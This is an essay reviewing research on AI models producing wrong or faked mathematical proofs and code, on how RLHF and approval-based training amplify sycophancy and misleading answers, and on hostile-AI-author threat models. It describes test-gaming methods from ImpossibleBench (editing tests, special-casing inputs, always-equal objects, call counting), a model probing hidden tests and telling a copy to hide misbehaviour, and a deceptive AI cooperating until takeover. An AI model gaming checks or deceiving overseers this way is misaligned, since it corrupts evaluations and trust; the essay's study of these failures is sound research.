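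A model can also be asked to prove something false. No genuine proof exists, so the only useful response is to say that the statement is false. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested this with theorems from advanced competitions. A language model changed each theorem into a plausible but false version, and an expert checked that the new versions were false. The test measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the user says. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, still accepted the false statement and tried to prove it 29% of the time.

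That figure is also from 2025. But the problem matters for research because nobody knows whether an open conjecture is true. Someone may ask in good faith for a proof that cannot exist.

### Open problems posed by Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia, which is based on Gemini Deep Think and checks its own answers, returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 and found the other 12 ambiguous.

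| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Error is the most common explanation here, even though every graded answer had passed Aletheia's own check. The share of wrong answers was probably even higher among the 488 it held back, but nobody graded those, so 13 out of 700 isn't a reliable success rate.

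The second row shows what would happen if a perfect checker removed every answer with an error. Of the 63 answers that remained, 50 would be correct but would not answer Erdős's question. These answers often turned a hard problem into a trivial one. Some of the blame lies with the people asking, since Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the website's definitions, and it often picked another legitimate meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out.

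Even the 13 successes were modest. The researchers once counted nine of the solutions as new, but that number fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier solutions in the literature. They judge that none of the four would merit a research paper by itself, and that most of the problems Aletheia resolved had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

Experts can also disagree about whether a proof is wrong. Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051 cited "standard comparison theorems" as the justification for an important step. Four of the five mathematicians who graded it thought this was acceptable, but the fifth thought it wasn't rigorous enough. They still disagreed after discussing it, and the researchers published a solution from another run instead.

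### A wrong proof, step by step

One answer that Feng and colleagues describe, from a different internal model, contains both an invalid step and a misstated question. It concerns a stronger version of problem 75, which is about graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that connect some pairs of them. Colouring a graph means giving each vertex a colour so that no edge connects two vertices of the same colour. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edges between them.

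The problem on the website was to find an infinite graph with two properties. Its chromatic number had to be ℵ₁, the smallest infinity greater than ℵ₀, which is the number of whole numbers. Every set of n vertices also had to contain an independent set whose size was at least some fixed fraction of n. The two properties are hard to combine because a graph that needs many colours usually has many edges.

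The model used a shift graph. Its vertices are the pairs (x, y) of elements of a very large ordered set D in which x comes before y, and an edge connects each pair (x, y) to every pair (y, z). The researchers' tidied-up version of the proof has three parts.

1. **Independent sets.** Take any n vertices and toss a coin for each element of D that appears in them, to put it in group A or group B. Keep the pairs with their first element in A and their second in B. No edge connects two of these, because the element they shared would have to be in both groups. Each pair has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving, so the average number of survivors is n/4, and some outcome of the tosses must keep at least that many.
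2. **No more than ℵ₁ colours are needed.** Choose D so that it has 2^ℵ₁ elements, which is the number of strings of 0s and 1s with ℵ₁ digits, and label each element with a different string. Colour the pair (x, y) according to the first position at which the labels of x and y differ, together with x's digit there. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same colour, x and y would have the same digit at a position where they differ, which is impossible.
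3. **ℵ₀ colours are not enough.** A theorem of Erdős and Richard Rado applies if D has more elements than there are real numbers. However we colour the pairs with ℵ₀ colours, there will be three elements x, y and z, in that order, for which (x, y) and (y, z) have the same colour. But an edge connects those two pairs, so the colouring isn't allowed.

The model made its invalid step in the third part. There are 2^ℵ₀ real numbers, so the argument works only if 2^ℵ₁ is greater than 2^ℵ₀. The standard axioms of set theory don't guarantee this, although it looks obvious because ℵ₁ is greater than ℵ₀. They leave open the possibility that 2^ℵ₁ and 2^ℵ₀ are equal. If they are, we can label the elements of D with strings of only ℵ₀ digits. The colouring method from the second part then uses only ℵ₀ colours, so the graph doesn't have the chromatic number that the proof claims. Feng and colleagues repaired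 the argument by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which states that 2^ℵ₀ equals ℵ₁. Under that assumption, 2^ℵ₁ is greater than 2^ℵ₀, because 2^ℵ₁ is always greater than ℵ₁.

Even the repaired proof doesn't answer the question Erdős had in mind. He wanted the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices, but he left this requirement out of one of his papers, and the website copied the incomplete version. The model's graph is too large, and a smaller shift graph wouldn't help. If it had only ℵ₁ vertices, D would have no more elements than there are real numbers, so ℵ₀ colours would be enough.

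The model also cited a result of Erdős and András Hajnal that doesn't exist, although the proof didn't depend on it. Essentially the same argument was already in a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, which the model didn't cite.

### The First Proof tests

The Erdős study leaves some doubt about whether each question was well posed and whether its answer was already available. *First Proof* (2026) introduced a way to avoid both problems. Mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research. They had already solved these questions but had never put the solutions online. They published the questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted while other people tested AI systems on the questions. The organisers didn't grade the results of this first round.

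In the second round, in June, Abouzaid and colleagues ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs, built by academic teams, that make many calls to publicly available models. The systems produced 39 solutions. Two or three expert referees assessed each one without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. To decide between minor and major revisions, a referee asked whether a competent mathematician could be trusted to fix the mistake without anyone checking the correction. Referees could not fail a correct solution for poor writing alone.

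Seven problems had at least one solution in the top two categories. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions. These figures count only the best of up to four attempts at each problem, so the share of individual solutions that were wrong could be much higher than three in ten.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports results from the third round, in which five systems each had 24 hours for ten problems. The academic system ProofCouncil got nine right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege (running on Claude Opus 5.5) three, and the open-weight system Humanize none.

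Scores in this round ran from −1 to 1, with zero for submitting nothing, so a system could score higher by declining a problem than by submitting a bad proof, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Siege declined five of the ten problems. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, so its submissions were still slightly less reliable than Astra's. With so few problems, the difference could easily be due to chance, but declining is only useful if a system can tell which of its proofs are wrong.

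### When only a verified proof counts

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) ruled out errors by accepting only proofs that a computer had checked. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his website that he considered especially difficult and interesting. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

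Astra's other 66 attempts ended without a verified proof. This count doesn't measure how often Astra would have presented a wrong proof if asked for an ordinary written one. In some of these attempts, Astra may also have found a correct argument but been unable to express it in Lean.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it settled three more conjectures, bringing the total to five. It settled two of the five on every attempt, six out of six for one and four out of four for the other. It failed to settle another 56 conjectures in any of 172 completed attempts. Repeated sampling helped with a few conjectures near the limit of the model's ability but made no difference to most of the conjectures.

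Two of the five conjectures were false. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. In problem 74, he and his co-authors suspected that a certain kind of graph existed, but Astra proved that it can't. If a mathematician had asked a model to prove either conjecture, any apparent proof would have been wrong. A correct answer was possible because the model was allowed to try to prove or disprove each one.

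### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. That is about 11 problems for each published family, but the ratio isn't a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct results it considered minor as well as failed attempts.

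The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers, Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the real share with mistakes is probably higher. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Human readers have to check the rest, and they haven't had long to do it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

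Independent checks have so far covered only a small part of this output. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families for reusable ideas and corrected some of their statements, hypotheses and counts, but did not certify the proofs.

### Wrong proofs and difficulty

The rule for posterior odds implies that the share of wrong proofs should rise as problems get harder and correct proofs get rarer. None of these studies tests this prediction properly. To do so, researchers would need to give one model problems across a wide range of difficulty, grade every answer to the same standard, and report the share of wrong proofs at each level.

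Comparing different studies does not show how a problem's difficulty affects the error rate, because the models improved between studies. The best model in early 2025 earned about a quarter of the marks on a contest for school students. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven out of ten research problems, even though these were harder.

The Erdős study offers some support within a single experiment, since the problems Aletheia solved were mostly easy for the right expert. But Feng and colleagues didn't rate the difficulty of the problems Aletheia got wrong, some of which may have been just as easy.

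The second round of First Proof is more informative because the contributors estimated how hard their problems were. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for about two weeks on his problem in metric geometry, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three specialists had needed four to five weeks for a problem about random processes, and one system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees. Richard Schwartz thought that someone who didn't know his published solution to a similar problem might work on this one for years. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting that solution, without citing it.

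The time that human experts had needed for these problems was a poor guide to whether the systems would succeed. The organisers had excluded problems that ordinary models could solve by a standard approach or from a nearby result in the literature, which may have hidden part of any link between the two. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems structured like results already in the literature. Distance from published work may therefore better predict how difficult a problem is for a model and when its proofs are likely to be wrong.

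## Fakes that pass inspection, and what training on approval adds

The content of a fake depends on the check it has to pass, whereas an honest error usually has nothing to do with who will check it. A mathematician who confuses two infinities in a proof does so whether the referee is strict or careless. Suppose a programmer has to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and one of the tests wrongly treats 7 as not prime. A function that stops looking for divisors too early contains an honest error, while one that is correct except for an extra line that answers "not prime" for 7 is a fake. If the test were wrong about 11 instead, the honest error would stay the same, but the faker would write the extra line for 11.

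A stricter check therefore helps much more against honest errors than against fakes, because an author who knows the tests can write a fake that passes them all.

A language model can produce a fake without anything like an intention to deceive. It may be imitating people who cheat or predicting what a hostile author would write, or its developers may have trained it to raise a score that fakes can also raise. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was trained to argue court cases and invented evidence. The researchers call an invented claim deception if the model can recognise that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the model can't. A reader sees the same false claim in both cases.

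### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model so its answers get higher scores from a reward model. If the score were all that mattered, the best possible model would always write the highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that even a perfect reward would cause it.

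Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base distribution π₀. Training aims for the model π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀)

where E[r(x)] is the average reward of the model's outputs, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the price of each unit of divergence. A low β means a weak penalty. The model that maximises J is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

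*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(x) as β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every model. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayesian inference. The base distribution is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence that the reward provides about each text, and π* is the posterior. If the reward is 1 for texts that pass a check and 0 for the rest, the odds of any passing text against any failing one are multiplied by exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, the probability of the failing texts falls to zero, which amounts to exact conditioning on passing the check. At any β, the odds between a sound proof and a fake that both pass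 are the same as in the base distribution.

Most reward models give graded scores, and then the odds do change:

π*(x) / π*(y) = [π₀(x) / π₀(y)] × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

On the Bayesian reading, a lower β makes the same score count as stronger evidence. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor exp(r(x)) to the tenth power, as if ten independent graders had all given the same score. But there is only one grader, which may have made a mistake, and counting its score ten times adds little evidence, just as the agreement of the five professors added little because the same elegant step had fooled them all.

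Real training only approximates this optimum. Hubinger and colleagues note that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. According to work they cite, the penalty yields a higher proxy score for the same divergence, but no more of the true reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet explain the finding that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

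### How a rare fake overtakes an honest answer

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a request. The honest answer has a base probability of 0.999 and a score of 8. The fake, which claims slightly more, has a base probability of 0.001 and a score of 8.5. These figures are invented, and the table shows what the formula gives for different values of β.

| β | Factor in favour of the fake | Share of answers that are fake | Average score |
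|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.2% | 8.00 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% | 8.01 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 8.06 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% | 8.48 |
| 0.025 | 485 million | over 99.999% | 8.50 |

The crossover is at a β of about 0.072, so halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the fake the usual answer instead of an occasional one. A developer who looked only at the average score would see an improvement in every row.

Making the fake rarer in the base distribution gives little protection. If its base probability fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, halving β would be enough for the fake to dominate the model's outputs again. The KL divergence of a model that always gave the fake would rise from 10 bits to 20.

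Best-of-n selects the fake whenever it appears among the samples, regardless of how much higher it scores. If each sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the fake, the fake has an even chance of appearing at least once in 693 samples.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) extend the comparison from single answers to classes of answers. They prove that training makes an undesirable trait more common exactly when the average of exp(r(x)/β) is higher among answers with the trait than among those without it. Under light training, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores. As β falls, the comparison depends increasingly on the few highest-scoring answers in each group.

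Training can therefore first suppress a trait and then bring it back. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and the other half are honest. The honest answers all score 5, and the flattering ones score 3, except for one in a thousand that scores 10. The share of flattering answers falls from 50% to 28% at a β of 2, and to 22% at a β of 1. At a β of 0.5 it rises to 96%, and nearly all of the flattering answers are now ones that score 10, because a few extreme scores decide the outcome, as with heavy-tailed errors.

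Shapira and colleagues expect the effect to nearly disappear if the base model is confident of the right answer, because flattering answers would be too rare to amplify much. This holds only when β is fairly high. In the first example, the honest answer started at 99.9% and still ended up less likely than the alternative.

### Training on human approval

Human judges, like reward models, have weaknesses that a fake can exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would teach models to exploit these weaknesses. One model answered questions about long passages and gave an argument for each answer, and another wrote short programs.

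For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. After training, 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computing students had ten minutes to judge each program.

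| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The readers found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the reader cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. Its programs became harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote for them. When the reward was true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

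In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program had cut them to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, what remained wasn't enough for the language model to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage at all, so it had no way to recognise the right answer.

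Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain models in the other two settings, but they found that the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

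The faulty version of the experiment is still somewhat relevant to improbable requests. Its model had seen a tenth of the passage and was judged by a grader who had seen none of it, much like a model asked for a proof beyond its ability by somebody who can't follow proofs. Under those conditions, training rewarded convincing arguments because there was little else to reward. But the experiment is weak evidence that the same thing happens when a model could have found the right answer.

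### Later studies of the same effect

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In a political neutrality test, the increases ranged from about 4% for paltering to 10% for weasel words.

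*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no such effect for a different kind of fake, an answer to a harmful request that only looks like compliance. The researchers compared six models, some trained only to imitate good answers and others also trained on human preferences. The models trained on preferences faked slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only six models, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

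The problem persists when AI models replace human judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained language models on scores from other models acting as judges. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced better results than those that didn't. But after enough training, even the small Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

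Training on approval doesn't always make fakes harder to detect, however. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* took claims that a model made at different stages of training, and tested whether versions of the model from different stages could tell if the evidence supported them. Every version was better at identifying inventions among the later claims, which suggests the inventions had become more obvious. But on the same claims, later versions made more mistakes than earlier ones, so the model had also become worse at recognising inventions.

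This is the reverse of what Wen and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different judges. Wen and colleagues measured whether people in a hurry accepted wrong answers, whereas the persuasion study measured whether a model could identify a fabrication when asked about it directly. A claim that is easy to expose by checking the evidence can still persuade people who don't check.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

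In most of these studies, someone had to decide which outputs were fakes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of a single test. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that to pass, a function would have to return, for example, both 4 and 5 for the same input.

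The researchers instructed the models to follow the specification if it disagreed with the tests, and not to modify the tests. A model could therefore pass only by violating the specification or tampering with the tests, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the faulty tests. For SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve fixing faults in large software projects, the researchers removed any faulty tests that the original solution could still pass. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, because it has no standard solutions.

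On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. On the one-off tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time in SWE-bench but only 2.9% in LiveCodeBench. More capable models generally cheated more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The models cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, which was the usual method for the Claude models. Others wrote special code for the test inputs, as in the prime number example. A third method was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. The fourth was to count calls to the function and change the answer each time, so that two contradictory tests both pass.

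Instructions had a large effect. The table gives GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks.

| Tasks | Instructions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles | Loose | 92% |
| Short puzzles | Strict | 1% |
| Large projects | Looser | 66% |
| Large projects | Strict | 54% |
| Large projects | Strict, with an option to stop and ask for human help | 9% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the specification. The loosest ones told it to follow the specification and also pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so it seems harsh to call every pass under those instructions cheating. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under another version that left out the request to pass the tests. Even under the strict instructions, o3 cheated 33% of the time. The option to ask for help made much less difference to Claude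 Opus 4.1 than to the OpenAI models.

Models also cheated more when they could submit up to ten attempts and learn which tests had failed. Their cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, while their average pass rate on the ordinary ones rose from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also worsened performance on the ordinary tasks.

Other language models, acting as monitors, detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the large projects. Like human readers, they missed more cheating when there was more code to hide it in.

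ImpossibleBench measures how often a model cheats when it has no honest way to pass, so its results don't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, where they can often succeed honestly. But if a developer used one of these impossible tests to filter samples or reward a model, every output that passed would be a fake, however rarely the original model cheated.

### Cheating and measured ability

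Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of software tasks.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
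|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not meaningful at this length |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

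All three ways of scoring have a weakness. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows, because it didn't try or gave up. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting cheats as successes measures the ability to pass the test by any means.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught so many minor offences, it would probably also have caught worse ones. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A fall in detected fakes could therefore mean that a model produces fewer fakes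 or that its fakes are harder to detect.

### Inference or optimisation

One explanation for all these fakes is that a model infers what kind of text is likely to meet a condition, and that text is more likely to be fake than genuine. A rival explanation is that training searches for whatever earns a high reward and finds fakes because the grader is flawed.

If inference causes the fakes, a base model should already produce them when the condition is demanding. They should resemble the fakes that people write, and training on a simple pass or fail signal should not change their share among the outputs that pass. If optimisation causes them, they should fit the weaknesses of the particular grader and become more common with further training, and some may not resemble anything a person would write.

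In the formula for π*, the base distribution largely determines the outcome when β is high, and the reward does when β is low. Russo shows that even exact conditioning is a form of optimisation. An agent that imitates its successes maximises its improvement, to a first approximation, within a limit on how far its choices may move. That limit uses the chi-squared divergence, which heavily penalises making a very rare action common. Raising the probability of an output from one in a million to certainty gives a KL divergence of 20 bits, but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

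Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting a model's KL divergence from a base model that imitates humans may not restrain it much, even if the humans are entirely trustworthy.

Their argument starts with an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could describe a person's behaviour, and halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length. For any program that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, so if the addition takes 100 bits, the imitator must give the longer program at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the probability it gives the shorter one. An agent can wait for the event and then behave like the longer program, and its KL divergence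 from the imitator over its whole lifetime won't exceed about 100 bits.

More data barely helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened, and simple things keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They also experimented with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student sounded, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) per conversation.

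When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which provided a reliable reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence, and longer conversations were at least as silent as short ones. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model as teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons.

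A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student. The imitator gave this behaviour a far higher probability than it has among people, and the agent found it. However, the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, in which behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is assumed to be simple because it is optimal. The silence was simple for unrelated reasons.

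The silent teacher counts against the idea that a model's fakes always resemble human ones, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. Mixtral's base distribution already gave silent conversations a probability of very roughly one in several hundred million. Someone who drew that many samples and kept the highest-scoring ones might have found them too.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

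The same question arises for genuine ability. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything new. If it only makes existing outputs more likely, it is close to conditioning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods only make existing outputs more likely. They compared models before and after training on automatically checked answers, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right.

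The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest primary-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that the trained models' reasoning was not particularly improbable for the base models.

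*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum (usually a progression from easier problems to harder ones) can take a model beyond its base. Part of the disagreement is about what "beyond" means. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to practically every text, so almost nothing is strictly beyond it. A thousand attempts will usually produce a solution with a surprisal of up to about 10 bits, but not one of 40 bits. Training in stages might reach the 40-bit solution, or an elaborate fake, by making each intermediate step common before moving on to the next.

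Yue and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with training reaching the Bayesian optimum, π*. If correct answers earn a higher reward than wrong ones, π* gives them at least as high a probability as the base distribution does on every problem. A model that reached this optimum could never fall behind its base, however many attempts each had. The trained models did fall behind, so they had become worse at some problems, either because training stopped short of the optimum or because its benefits didn't carry over to the test problems.

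The persuasion study found another departure from the theory. After training, the model was worse at judging evidence when asked to. Reweighting its arguments alone would not have affected this ability, so training had changed more than the mix of arguments.

GPT-5's sensitivity to instructions in ImpossibleBench fits the inference account, in which changing the context changes which behaviour is likely. But developers also train models to follow instructions, which could produce the same sensitivity. GPT-5.6 Sol's search for hidden tests looks more like optimisation, although the model could have learned the idea from the many texts about breaking into software.

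A more direct test would use a task with a pass-or-fail check that both sound and fake answers can pass. Researchers could sample a base model until they had several hundred passing answers, and have experts determine how many were fakes. They could then train the same model to pass the check and count again. If training only conditions the model on passing, the share of fakes among the passing answers to each problem should stay the same. A clear increase would be evidence that training favours fakes for some other reason. None of these studies made that comparison, and ImpossibleBench can't provide it, because all its passing answers are fakes before and after training.

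## When the likeliest author of an excellent text is a hostile AI

Suppose a model has to predict an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, such a game most likely came from two exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to show that asking a model for higher quality can change which author it predicts as most likely.

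They expect the same to happen with other kinds of work. As AI systems improve and write more of the internet, an unusually good text will become stronger evidence of an AI author. Mathematics may already have reached this point. A model whose training data included OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would have some reason to attribute a surprising new proof to an AI.

An earlier version of GPT-3.5 showed a hint of this behaviour. The researchers had it continue the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, it continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly after the heading, it continued with "Sophia". They suggest that the model may have inferred from its own prose that an AI was writing. But Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot, and OpenAI's further training may have inclined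 the model to call itself an AI. The article was also mediocre, so the example is not evidence about the effect of quality.

### Competent authors with bad intentions

The danger comes from a hostile AI author, not from one that is trying to help. Hostile here means that the AI is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. If a model attributes a text to such an AI, it will predict what that AI would write.

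Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) illustrates why tests of ability don't remove this danger. A prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher, and the model, writing as Alice, does well on research tasks. The model might be portraying a skilled researcher who wants to help, an overconfident one who happened to do well, or a hostile AI that is cooperating until it can take over. If the prompt also credits Alice with correct proofs of 132 theorems, the overconfident researcher becomes much less likely. But a hostile AI could have written the proofs too, so they do little to distinguish it from the helpful researcher.

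The prompt could instead state that Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. Few people could solve that many. A hostile AI might solve them, or it might take over the world and manipulate the researchers and the programs. Jermyn suggests asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them, which would expose a false claim but would not expose a deceptive AI that can write correct proofs.

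If a model predicts an alignment textbook by an AI that wants to seize power, the textbook will serve that purpose, and readers who follow it may build what the AI wanted, even though the AI exists only in the model's prediction. James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, imagine an AI that has secretly taken over its world and makes people produce a thousand years of sham alignment research. It suspects that its world may be a simulation, or that people in other possible worlds will use a model to predict its world and copy the research. The AI loses little by pretending for a thousand years, and it could gain influence over those people too.

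Hubinger and colleagues accept that many hostile AIs wouldn't bother to write such a text, but their argument only requires the model to predict that some would. The training data doesn't need to include any text by a hostile AI. A model that can represent the possibility of a hostile AI author will give it some probability, and that probability rises when somebody asks for work that people are unlikely to produce.

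### The hostile-author floor

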